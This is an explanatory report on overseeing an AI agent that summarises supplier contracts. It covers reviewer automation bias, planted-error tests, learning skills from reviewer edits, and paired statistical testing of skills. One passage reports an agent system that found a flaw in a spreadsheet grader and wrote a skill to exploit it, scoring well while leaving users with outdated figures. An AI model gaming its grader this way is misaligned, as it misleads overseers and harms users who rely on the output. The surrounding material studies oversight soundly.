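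A contract reviewer can be just as busy and learn just as little. She could reread the 90-day summary, recalculate the deadline and ask the agent whether it is sure, but she wouldn't uncover the amendment unless the agent happened to go back to the folder. One interviewee said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes," "no" or a request to fix something. In the experiment, participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have spent the pauses reading and thinking, although the logs can't prove that.

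Skill in the subject seemed to help. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds for contracts, the procurement team should choose reviewers who know supplier agreements well, even if they rarely use AI.

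The 39% comes from short coding tasks with planted defects, and the detection rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so 39% shouldn't be used as a standard detection rate in planning.

### Finished-looking work and label leakage

People also judge accuracy by appearance. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign that the content was right. This shortcut used to be fairly useful in an office, because someone who had formatted a report carefully had often checked the figures too, but an agent can produce the same formatting without checking anything.

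In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed how professionals handled this. They gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at one technology company 30 minutes with the same agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task adapted from a real hiring test. The data didn't record who had left, which was stated in the brief, so participants had to construct a substitute.

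The usual result was **label leakage**, in which a model's inputs already contain the answer it is supposed to predict. For example, suppose the agent labels everyone who works long hours and rarely meets their manager as "likely to leave", then trains a model to predict that label from working hours and meetings with managers. The model will be right more than 90% of the time because it only has to reproduce the agent's own rule, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it can predict who actually leaves. The notebook (a file that combines code, results and explanations) looks complete, but the high accuracy should worry the reader.

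Eleven of the 20 notebooks had this leakage, or 11 of the 15 that contained a trained model. None of the 11 participants who submitted them noticed, including four whom the study classed as experts. Two participants had an agent check or criticize the work, and both submitted complete notebooks without catching the leakage. The researchers' own model grader also missed it in some notebooks, and people had to correct its scores.

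Participants who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the assignment but understood less of what they submitted. Ma and colleagues also state in the abstract that these participants' solutions were more often invalid, but the evidence for this is weak. Notebooks from participants who steered the implementation themselves scored 62% for validity on average, compared with 52% when participants left it to the agent. They didn't test that difference for statistical significance, and only 17 notebooks had enough content to score.

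Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no better. Novices were also less involved than they had said they usually were, by about one point on a five-point scale. A manager therefore can't rely on reviewers' promises to check carefully, even sincere ones.

This was a small study at a single company. Job applicants had originally been given several days for the assignment, so some participants might have found the leakage with more time. A contract reviewer's job is easier in one respect, because the correct notice period is somewhere in the folder, whereas no file in the study recorded who had left.

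### What happens when people see the AI's answer

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether an AI's suggestions help people catch its mistakes. They selected questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy on the test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%.

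Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where participants improved by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it had answered wrongly, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance, so the suggestions didn't measurably help or hurt them there. Participants tended to stick with the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

The participants were members of the public, and some of the questions would have been hard for anyone outside the field. Professionals may do better with AI drafts in their own field. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the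 drafts reduced their workload.

Frequent editing shows that the clinicians were engaged, but not that they caught the errors. Researchers commonly measured message length and how much of the text had changed. By these measures, a doctor who rewrites a friendly greeting and leaves the wrong dose has edited more than one who corrects a single digit. The procurement team's correction log has the same problem because it lists only the errors reviewers found.

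### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report* calls the assignment an "independent assurance review". The department published the report on 4 July 2025. In August, it emerged that some of its references didn't exist.

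Fortune (2025) reports that Christopher Rudge, a Sydney University academic who studies health and welfare law, found the errors and alerted the media. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations told Deloitte in emails, which are on the department's website, that the allegations were serious and asked for a response the same day. It also asked the firm to check every reference and citation, and a deputy secretary wrote that she expected "your personal assurance" on the corrections.

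Deloitte admitted using AI in a report for the government and agreed to refund part of its fee (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The report's errors included three nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The corrected version, published in October, omitted more than a dozen false references and footnotes. The fee was 440,000 Australian dollars, or about US$290,000 (Newsday, 2025).

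Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone at Deloitte checked the references, but the false ones got past both the firm that wrote the report and the department that published it. False references are among the easier errors to find. At three minutes each, one person can check 100 references in five hours. But a reader who sees 100 tidy references may feel that somebody has already checked them.

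In NDTV's *Deloitte to repay Australian government after AI errors found in official report*, Rudge complains that the corrected version sometimes replaced a single false reference with five or more others. Even real references don't show that a claim is supported if someone chose them after writing it. The reviewer still has to open each source and check whether it supports the sentence.

### Reading the source before the draft

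Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. The obvious countermeasure is to have reviewers form their own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* classes this as a **cognitive forcing function**, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, and cites research in which such steps reduced over-reliance.

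For the contract summaries, the reviewer would open the signed documents and write down the notice period before looking at the agent's page. The rubric already requires her to read the notice clause and every signed amendment, so much of this is not extra work. However, she can't use the clause numbers in the summary to find the right passages. If that adds five minutes per contract, the new order adds 16 hours 40 minutes a month for all 200 contracts, but only 3 hours 20 minutes for the 40 with amendments. These figures are illustrative, and the team should time a few reviews before deciding.

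Having reviewers write their own answer before reading the agent's works best when the answer is short and factual. A reviewer can't do this for a 30-page market analysis, but she could first list five facts she expects to find in it.

### Showing the evidence beside the claim

*Trusting the Tool* summarizes mixed research on explanations. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. So putting each claim next to the passage it came from, though it seems natural, may not always help.

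Reviewers can miss an error even when the evidence is in the document. In a second part of their study, Ma and colleagues asked the same professionals to find faults in a flawed notebook without AI. About 70% objected to a decision, stated in the text, to exclude from the analysis people who didn't use a certain tool. But nobody noticed that elsewhere the text explained what a negative correlation would mean, although the correlation reported was −0.005, which is practically zero.

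A citation can also make an incomplete answer more convincing. If the review screen shows "90 days" beside clause 14, the reviewer will confirm that the clause matches and move on. The screen should instead show every passage about notice in the signed documents, which a search program can collect without relying on the agent's choice of sources. This takes some work to build, and the program may miss passages in badly scanned contracts, so the screen should also list the files the program couldn't read.

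Breaking the review into smaller questions is another option, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues had a model divide hard problems into parts and pass the uncertain parts to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, fell by almost 42 on difficult science questions and didn't change on tests of spotting deception. Each of these results comes from a small number of questions. In one kind of deception test, the model's questions covered the gardening advice in a conversation but not whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. A person should therefore write the review questions, because an agent that has overlooked an amendment is unlikely to include a question about amendments.

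### Planting errors

A team can find out how much its reviewers miss by planting errors in the work they check. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in AI-written plans for essays and reports to detect both people who trusted faulty work and people who distrusted sound work. A team's own test also needs sound work, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

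Suppose a colleague changes one field in 20 of the month's 200 summaries, and the reviewers catch 14 of the changes. Their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. If they also found 14 real errors that month, a 70% rate implies that there were about 20 and that six escaped. Given the interval, between about two and 15 could have escaped. This estimate is imprecise but far more informative than the correction log alone.

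The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers will catch a notice period of 9,000 days, but that won't show the team whether they would catch a missed amendment. Someone must also restore the 20 altered fields before release, and a script should block the batch until that is done. Reviewers should know that the test exists, but not which pages it affects. If they aren't told about it, the first person to discover it may reasonably feel tricked.

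It is less clear whether planted errors also make people more careful. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had six participants, but the result suggests that the extra caution after a visible failure may fade quickly.

Specific feedback might last longer. After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants aimed their checks better in the second round, though they checked no more often. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, because the study had no comparison group that went without feedback. Even so, telling a reviewer "you missed the second amendment in this folder" seems more useful than telling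 her to be careful.

### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 70% of serious errors and a second catches 70% of the rest, together they catch 91%. This assumes that they miss errors independently, which is unlikely. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 70% on average, but together they catch only about 85%. In the hardest task in the coding experiment, participants fixed 8% of the silent defects. Two independent reviewers with that success rate would catch about 15%.

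Anthropic's test suggests that a second check can add little. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of those 116. That is about 5%, well below their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, so the commands the program missed were also harder for people to catch. The result may be different with two human reviewers, but neither Dissanayake and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested a second human reviewer.

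A full second review of the summaries would take another 100 hours a month. If the second reviewer checks only the must-pass items, and only for the 40 contracts with amendments, the review takes 10 hours at 15 minutes per contract. She should work from the signed documents and not see her colleague's verdict, or she will tend to agree with it. It also helps to keep each reviewer responsible for her own verdict, since each can easily assume that the other one looked.

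### Limiting the volume

Giving people fewer things to approve may help, judging by the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. They may check plans more carefully because plans come up less often, or they may find more to disagree with. Either way, approving hundreds of tiny steps seems a poor use of a reviewer's attention.

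Too little time per item is also a problem. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model reviewing financial drafts, so the numbers don't describe people. The researchers varied how many times the model could look up lines in company statements. It caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A human reviewer who has time for three comparisons on a page that needs nine may face a similar limit, however alert she is.

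In a related experiment, the researchers told the model that 3% of the drafts were defective when 30% actually were, and it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. People may react differently, but managers should still avoid telling reviewers that the agent is "basically always right". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. Managers can use the planted errors and correction log to give reviewers a realistic figure.

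The procurement team could limit each reviewer to eight summaries, or four hours of review, per day. The 200 summaries would then take one person 25 working days, which is more than a month has, so a second employee would have to learn to review them. The total review time would stay at 100 hours. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people through oversight work to protect their attention, and having two trained reviewers would make that easier.

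The limit of eight a day is a guess, since none of these studies measured how many contracts a person can review well in a day. The team can plant errors in the first and last summaries of the day, and lower the limit if reviewers miss more of the late ones. With 20 planted errors a month, it may take half a year to see a difference.

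## Turning accepted outputs into reusable instructions

The team has to turn a reviewer's corrections into instructions so that she doesn't have to correct the same kind of mistake several times a week. It can draw on four kinds of material, all of them incomplete.

| Material | What the team can learn from it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted summary | The layout, wording and level of detail that passed review | How the agent reached each entry, and any error the reviewer missed |
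| Reviewer's edits | What the reviewer thought was wrong or disliked | Her reasons, and whether she checked the parts she left alone |
| Trace | Which files the agent opened and what it searched for | Whether a step affected the result, and what the unopened files contained |
| Failed run | Where this kind of work can go wrong | Which of the many steps caused the failure |

The team should keep these records together. Once the reviewer has changed 90 days to 180 in the summary, it looks the same as one the agent got right the first time. The edit shows that the agent was wrong, and the trace shows that it never opened the amendment. From the finished page alone, a colleague could learn how to lay out a summary but not how to avoid the mistake.

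### How edits become stated preferences

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method for learning from edits without retraining the model. They assume that a person edits a text because of preferences that can be put into words, such as "bullet points, brief". In their framework, PRELUDE, the agent guesses the user's preference from earlier edits for each new document and writes a text *y*, which the user changes to *y′*. The edit distance Δ(*y*, *y′*) is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn *y* into *y′*. The aim is to keep the total edit distance over all rounds as low as possible.

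The CIPHER algorithm stores a short description of the preference behind each past edit. When a new document arrives, it finds the most similar earlier documents (up to five in the experiments), has the model merge their descriptions into one, and adds the result to the agent's prompt. The user can read and correct these descriptions.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER for 200 rounds on each of two tasks, with GPT-4 simulating a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Matching similar documents was essential. Two simpler methods that learned a single preference for all document types needed more editing on summaries than no learning at all (about 58,000 and 65,000 tokens, compared with 48,000). The procurement team could make the same mistake if it applied a reviewer's preferences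 for software licences to building leases.

CIPHER can also miss important corrections to contracts. If an edit is no larger than a set threshold, the algorithm treats its current description as correct and learns nothing new. Changing "90" to "180" and "2 October" to "4 July" affects only a few tokens, so with a threshold slightly above that, CIPHER would ignore the most important correction on the page.

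### Learning from real reviewers

Simulated users may also make the problem look too easy. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested simplified versions of these methods with GPT-4o as the simulated user and with 30 people. With the simulated user, both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edited example. With people, giving the model past edits as examples produced no significant improvement. A method that wrote down preferences did improve results, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to have edited only by cutting sentences.

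The written preferences were often too vague to use. The model correctly noted that a user had shortened a summary "significantly", but it didn't record the lengths, and later summaries were no shorter. It also recorded little about which parts people had removed or why. The study was small and excluded more than half of the participants who finished, many of them for rushing. The model was old, and a newer one might describe the edits better, but no model can reliably recover a reason that the reviewer never gave.

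Gröner and Chiou point out that a person may leave a summary unedited because it is good or because they made little effort. The team therefore shouldn't count an unedited text as evidence for an instruction unless someone checked it.

Other systems filter the edits before learning from them. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that records each line before and after a support worker changes it. Since some changes reflect personal taste or the needs of one case, a model checks every edited line and people check a sample. A stronger model rewrites the lines that fail. *DoubleAgents* (2025) prompts a model to describe an edit and its context without guessing the motive. For emails, it learns only from changes to format and style, not content such as specific dates.

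Ignoring dates makes sense for emails, where the right date differs each time, but in a contract summary a changed date may be the only sign that the agent missed an amendment. The reason for the change is useful for other contracts, even though the new date isn't. The procurement team could ask reviewers to add a few words to each substantive change, such as "signed amendment overrides clause 14". Writing the reason down takes seconds while the contract is open, and much less time than a colleague would need to work it out a month later.

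Edits can also be used to train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several methods and finds that none is always best, although a simple combination of them worked best in the two areas tested. Most office teams will find written instructions more practical.

### Ordered steps or a description of the rules

The team also has to choose what form its instructions take. Kang and colleagues compared two. A **workflow plan** lists the steps in order, including what to check and when to stop. An **operational ontology** describes the things involved, how they relate to each other and which changes the rules allow, but leaves the order of work to the agent. For the contract summaries, the two could begin like this:

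- **Workflow plan:** "Open the main agreement. Open each signed amendment, oldest first. Find the notice period now in force, then calculate the deadline."
- **Operational ontology:** "A signed amendment replaces the clause it names. An unsigned draft changes nothing. A schedule is part of the agreement."

Kang and colleagues had a model write both kinds of skill from traces, using up to 50 traces per skill. An agent running GPT-5.4 had already attempted each task ten times without a skill, so the researchers knew which runs had passed. They gave the skill-writing model one of three kinds of evidence. The first was passing runs only, from tasks the agent nearly always passed. The second was three passing and two failing runs per task, labelled by outcome, from tasks the agent passed only some of the time. The third was the same mixed runs without labels. The agent then used the finished skills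 on tasks that had contributed no traces.

ThinkingBox-Bench, the first of the two benchmarks, consists of support requests in five settings, such as a bank's IT desk and a hotel's booking service. The other is APEX-Agents, the set of banking, consulting and law tasks mentioned earlier. The table shows how far each kind of skill moved the pass rate, in percentage points:

| Skill and evidence | ThinkingBox-Bench (48.9% without a skill) | APEX-Agents (26.6% without a skill) |
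| --- | --- | --- |
| Workflow plan, successes only | +2.4 | +1.1 |
| Workflow plan, mixed runs with labels | +3.8 | +0.4 |
| Workflow plan, mixed runs without labels | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Ontology, successes only | −0.5 | +1.6 |
| Ontology, mixed runs with labels | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Ontology, mixed runs without labels | −0.4 | +0.9 |

These gains are modest. On APEX-Agents, whose tasks are closer to the procurement team's work, no configuration gained more than 1.6 points overall, and none of the gains was statistically significant after adjusting for the six comparisons. Results also varied more between fields than the averages suggest, from a loss of 4.4 points in hotel booking to a gain of 7.3 in bank IT support.

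Workflow plans scored 1.7 points higher than ontologies on ThinkingBox-Bench, but ontologies scored slightly higher on APEX-Agents. Format may not explain the whole difference, because each workflow plan covered all the tasks in a field, while each ontology covered only one group of them.

Workflow plans and ontologies seem to suit different tasks. One bank request required the agent to open a ticket, ask for approval and mark the request as pending. The agent passed 12 of 15 runs with workflow plans but only 4 with ontologies, often because it stopped after opening the ticket. On a group hotel booking with three room upgrades, it passed all five runs with the ontology but only one with the workflow plan. It charged the group once with the ontology, but made 14 payments across the five runs with the workflow plan. The researchers picked these cases after seeing the results, so the evidence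 is only suggestive.

Contract summaries involve both kinds of difficulty. The agent has to open every file before it writes anything and know which document overrides which. A skill that combines steps and rules seems sensible, although Kang and colleagues didn't test one.

### What failed runs and labels add

On ThinkingBox-Bench, skills based on a labelled mix of successful and failed runs scored higher than skills based on successes alone, by an average of 2.4 points across the two forms of skill. In one task, which involved a laptop that wouldn't turn on, the agent left the request on hold in all five runs when its workflow plan was based on successes only, but completed the replacement in four of five when the plan was based on mixed runs. The failures may have revealed a decision that never came up in successful runs of easier tasks. However, the two sets of runs also came from different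 tasks, so the failures may not explain the whole improvement.

Withholding the labels lowered scores on ThinkingBox-Bench by an average of 3.1 points across the two forms (95% interval: 1.4 to 4.7). On APEX-Agents the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The instructions for writing the skills also changed slightly when there were no labels, so the labels may not account for the whole 3.1-point drop.

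A procurement team can treat its reviewers' verdicts as labels, but they are less reliable than those in ThinkingBox-Bench, which compares the final records with a known correct state. A reviewer can approve a wrong notice period. The team should therefore expect less benefit from its labels unless it rechecks the summaries it learns from.

Even correct labels don't prevent bad generalizations. In one car insurance task, the agent had to add an excluded driver to a policy. The skill based on labelled runs required a signed form, a rule taken from a case in another state. The agent failed all five runs with this skill but passed four with the skill based on unlabelled runs. The original case did require the form, so a reviewer who checked the rule against that case would have found it correct.

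Kang and colleagues also tried choosing tasks and runs at random and hiding the outcomes, as a company with no record of which runs succeeded might have to. None of the five ThinkingBox-Bench fields showed a clear gain or loss. On APEX-Agents, workflow plans raised scores by 4.5 points in management consulting, and ontologies raised them by 2.5 points in law. A team that doesn't know which runs succeeded can still learn something from its traces, but it can't count on an improvement.

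### Why studies disagree about agent-written skills

If an agent could write good skills by itself, the team could skip much of this work. Two studies of the same set of tasks seem to have conflicting results on whether it can.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks in eight fields, each with a script that checks the result. Contributors supplied curated skills, which had to teach a general procedure without giving away the answer. In three configurations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills. It could read the assignment and look at the files, but was told not to solve the task directly. A new session then attempted the task with those skills.

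| Agent and model | No skill | Skill written before solving | Curated skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points, while skills the agents wrote themselves left them 8.1 to 11.5 points below their scores with no skill. To find out why, Li and colleagues read some of the traces with the most extreme results. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content can't have affected the outcome. In one Claude Code task, the agent used up the run writing the skill and never submitted anything. It had produced a correct file while preparing the skill, but had saved it only in a temporary folder.

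Some of the skills that agents did use presented errors as fact. A skill for calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan wrongly stated that the measurements were in millimetres, which made the answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill specifically warned against this assumption. The researchers later changed the checking script to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so part of that failure came from the test. The clearest success was also misleading, because the skill listed the exact faults in that task's files and was effectively an answer key.

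In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent first attempted each task. If a run succeeded, the agent turned it into a skill, and the researchers then gave the agent the same task five more times. On 75 of the SkillsBench tasks, the average score rose from 46.95% to 53.42%.

The agent produced usable skills for only 47 of the 75 tasks, and the other 28 counted as zero. The published averages imply that the agent had also scored zero on those 28 without a skill, so the entire gain came from tasks it could already solve at least some of the time. Its score on those tasks rose from 74.9% to 85.2%. The averages also imply that human-written skills raised its score on the other 28 to about 24%. Skills distilled from the agent's own successes can make it more reliable on tasks it sometimes solves, but people can supply knowledge it never found.

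Codex with GPT-5.5 allows the closest comparison, since it appears in both studies. Its score fell by 11.3 points when it wrote skills before solving the tasks, and rose by 2.7 when it wrote them from successful runs. The task sets and some procedures differed, but the results suggest that having a working solution matters a great deal. A model that hasn't done the task has to guess which details will cause trouble.

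The other important difference is what happened after the skill was written:

| Study | Source of the skill | Where the agent used it | Change in score, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | The assignment and its files, before solving | The same task | −11.5 to −8.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | One successful run | The same task | +6.5 |
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 50 runs of several tasks | Different tasks in the same field | −0.5 to +3.8 |

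Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retesting on the same task may overstate the gain. They inspected the skills and found no hard-coded answers, but some contained file names, folder paths or numerical ranges from the original run. Such details help when the same task is repeated, but may be wrong for another. Even on the same task, one skill for controlling a heating system lowered the score from 80% to 20%, because a calibration method that had worked once didn't work reliably on later runs.

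Next month's contracts will differ from this month's, so the procurement team's situation is closest to the one Kang and colleagues tested. The team should expect a small improvement, or possibly none, from a skill that a model writes unaided. The much larger gains from curated skills are a good reason to have someone who knows contracts edit the draft.

That person doesn't need to write a manual. In SkillsBench, tasks with short and medium-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, while those with the longest skills gained only 0.7. But the last group had only five tasks, and each group contained different tasks, so length may not be the cause. The skills in Lin and colleagues' study had a median of 310 lines, nearly twice as many as the human-written ones, yet did slightly better on the 47 tasks. Content probably matters more than length. On the ten tasks that gained most in SkillsBench,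 useful skills included the right data source, the exact file format or a working script. For contract deadlines, a tested script that subtracts the notice period is better than a paragraph explaining how to count days.

### Three summaries become a skill

Suppose the procurement team has no skill yet and wants to write one from three accepted summaries. The contracts and figures are illustrative. Contract A is the one with the 90-day mistake, B is a software licence and C covers lift maintenance.

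| Contract | What the reviewer changed | What the trace shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Corrected the notice period from 90 to 180 days and the deadline from 2 October to 4 July. Moved the deadline to the top. | The agent opened only the main agreement. |
| B | Deleted a paragraph on data protection. Moved the deadline to the top. | The agent opened a newer, unsigned draft but used the signed agreement. It found no clause headed "Limitation of liability" and wrote "not found" for the cap. |
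| C | Moved the deadline to the top. | The agent opened a signed amendment and used it. It found no clause headed "Limitation of liability" and wrote "not found" for the cap. |

A model reads the summaries, edits and traces, then proposes six instructions. A colleague who knows contracts checks each instruction against the signed documents and asks the reviewer about any edit she can't explain.

| Proposed instruction | Verdict | Reason |
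| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read every signed amendment and report the amended text. | **General rule** | It would have prevented the error in A, and it worked in C. |
| 2. Put the notice deadline at the top. | **General rule** | The reviewer made this change in all three, and the rubric rewards it. |
| 3. Ignore unsigned drafts, even newer ones. | **General rule** | Only B had a draft, but the rubric requires the signed text in force. |
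| 4. Subtract 180 days from the renewal date. | **Accident of one contract** | The 180 days apply only to A. |
| 5. Leave out data protection. | **Accident of one contract** | The buyer for B already had a separate data protection agreement. |
| 6. If no clause is headed "Limitation of liability", write "not found" for the cap. | **Missed error** | Both B and C have a cap, but it is in a schedule at the back. |

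Counting examples would have misled the team, because instruction 6 is wrong despite being based on two contracts, while instruction 3 is right with only one. If the agent keeps making the same error and the reviewer keeps missing it, the error looks like an established practice. The trace records how the agent searched, but the team needs the signed contracts to see that the search was too narrow.

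The risk grows with the number of examples. If 10 of 190 approved summaries contain an unseen error, as in the earlier illustration, a random sample of three has about a 15% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of ten has about a 43% chance. Rechecking three summaries at 30 minutes each takes an hour and a half, which is little time for instructions that will affect 200 summaries a month.

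The colleague deletes instructions 4 and 5, rewrites 6 and ends up with four lines:

```
1. Open every signed document, including amendments and schedules. Ignore unsigned drafts.
2. Where a signed amendment changes a clause, report the amended text.
3. Subtract the notice period in force from the renewal date. Put the deadline in the first three lines.
4. Search every signed document for limits on liability. Write "not found" only if there are none.
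```

She also keeps a note of which contracts support each line of the skill and which conflict with it. Kang and colleagues required their skill-writing model to keep a similar record, with observations separate from inferences. If the team later finds another error in one of the three summaries, it can use the note to see which lines to reconsider. She keeps the note outside the skill so the agent doesn't have to read it on every run.

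The four lines are only a draft until the team has tried them on held-out contracts. But buyers are already using the summaries of B and C, so the team corrects both liability caps straight away, then checks every other summary that says "not found".

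## Testing an instruction before it goes into use

The four-line skill makes sense to the colleague who edited it, but nobody has yet seen the agent use it, and another careful reading would add little. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA scored 145 skills without running them. A program that checked each skill's structure passed 94.5% of them, and a model that graded clarity passed 86.2%, but the two sets of scores were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.14). Neither score could show whether an agent would open the skill at the right time or what it would do next.

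### Running the same tasks with and without the skill

The team needs a paired test, in which the agent attempts the same held-out contracts with and without the new instruction:

1. Freeze the agent. Record the model version, the harness, the tools and the other installed skills, and keep them the same in both conditions.
2. Choose the held-out contracts before running anything.
3. Run every contract several times in each condition, using a new session each time.
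4. Score all the summaries against the same rubric.
5. Count gains (contracts that only pass with the instruction) separately from regressions.
6. Read the regressions, then adopt, revise or reject the instruction.

A team changing an existing skill should compare the new version with the current one. An occasional run with no skill is also useful, because Kevin and colleagues found that a skill can add less as the underlying model improves.

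*Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) fixed its split between learning tasks and test tasks before any run. Without that rule, somebody could drop an awkward contract after seeing the results. The test set should include contracts the agent already handles well, since only those can reveal a regression. *GRASP* (2026), a method for updating skills automatically, draws up to half of its test tasks from past successes and up to half from past failures. A set balanced this way is good for finding both improvements and regressions, but the net gain measured on it won't match the gain on an ordinary month's contracts.

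The test set also needs variety. *Who Belongs in the Eval Set?* (2026) describes a program that adds a new task if it isn't a near-copy of an old one and covers something the set tests poorly. For the procurement team, the first contract with no fixed end date would add much more to the set than a tenth standard software licence.

Fifty contracts, run three times in each condition, make 300 summaries. The agent needs 25 hours to write them, but a reviewer would need 150 hours to check them at 30 minutes each. It is cheaper to prepare an answer key. If somebody takes 30 minutes per contract to record the correct dates, notice period and liability cap, the key takes 25 hours, and a script can then score those entries in every later test. (These figures are illustrative.)

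The scoring also needs to be checked. Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026) report in *EvoSkill v2* that an earlier version of their system found a fault in a spreadsheet benchmark's grader, which read the values stored beside formulas without recalculating them. The system wrote a skill telling the agent to repair the formula text and never recalculate. An agent that follows such a skill scores well but leaves the user with outdated numbers.

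### Why each task needs several runs

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, even with the same instructions. Huang and colleagues had agents attempt each task three times. Between 7% and 21% of the spreadsheet tasks had both passes and failures, as did 16% to 53% of the banking support tasks.

Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 50 contracts, and the new skill has no effect. With one run in each condition, the team would see an average of eight gains and eight regressions. If it counts a contract as passed only when at least two of three runs pass, the average falls to between four and five of each. Repeated runs also show which contracts are borderline, which helps the team avoid drawing conclusions from one unlucky run.

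### A net gain that could be luck

Suppose the test of the four-line skill gives these results, with each contract counted once by the two-out-of-three rule:

| | Passes with the skill | Fails with the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Passes without it** | 29 | 4 |
| **Fails without it** | 10 | 7 |

The agent passes 33 of 50 contracts without the skill and 39 with it, a net gain of 12 percentage points, from 66% to 78%. Many managers would adopt the skill immediately based on that result.

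Only the 14 contracts whose result changed can show which condition is better. If the skill made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a regression, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4, in either direction:

*p* = 2 × (1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2^14 ≈ 0.18.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 heads. A useless skill would produce a split this uneven about 18% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that the skill helps. A standard 95% interval for the net gain runs from about −2 to +26 points. With 100 contracts and the same proportions (20 gains and 8 regressions), *p* would be about 0.04. Repeating runs or adding graders doesn't increase the number of contracts.

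Small tests are a problem because the true effect may also be small. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) ran 607 tasks with and without human-written skills and found a small average gain for every model. Kevin and colleagues report a larger gain, about 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale of outcome accuracy, but they asked the skills' authors for test tasks, and those authors probably chose situations they had written the skills for.

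According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), several automatic systems skip this step and save any new version that is well formed and different from the old one. Others keep a change whenever the average score rises. Wang, Xia and colleagues point out in *SAGE* (2026) that the second rule would accept a change that produced 15 gains and 14 regressions, and that the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. In their tests, changes accepted under this rule broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks the agent had already solved, depending on the benchmark and model.

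Their alternative accepts a change only if gains outnumber regressions by more than chance would explain and the share of broken tasks stays below a limit. A change with eight gains and no regressions passes the significance test, but one with five gains and three regressions doesn't. The team can also give regressions extra weight. If one regression counts as much as two gains, the four-line skill scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, barely positive. The test is then whether gains would make up more than two thirds of all changed results in the long run, and the one-sided *p* is about 0.48. This stricter rule gave the highest final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and fewer regressions in 19 of them.

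### How often skills break work that was fine

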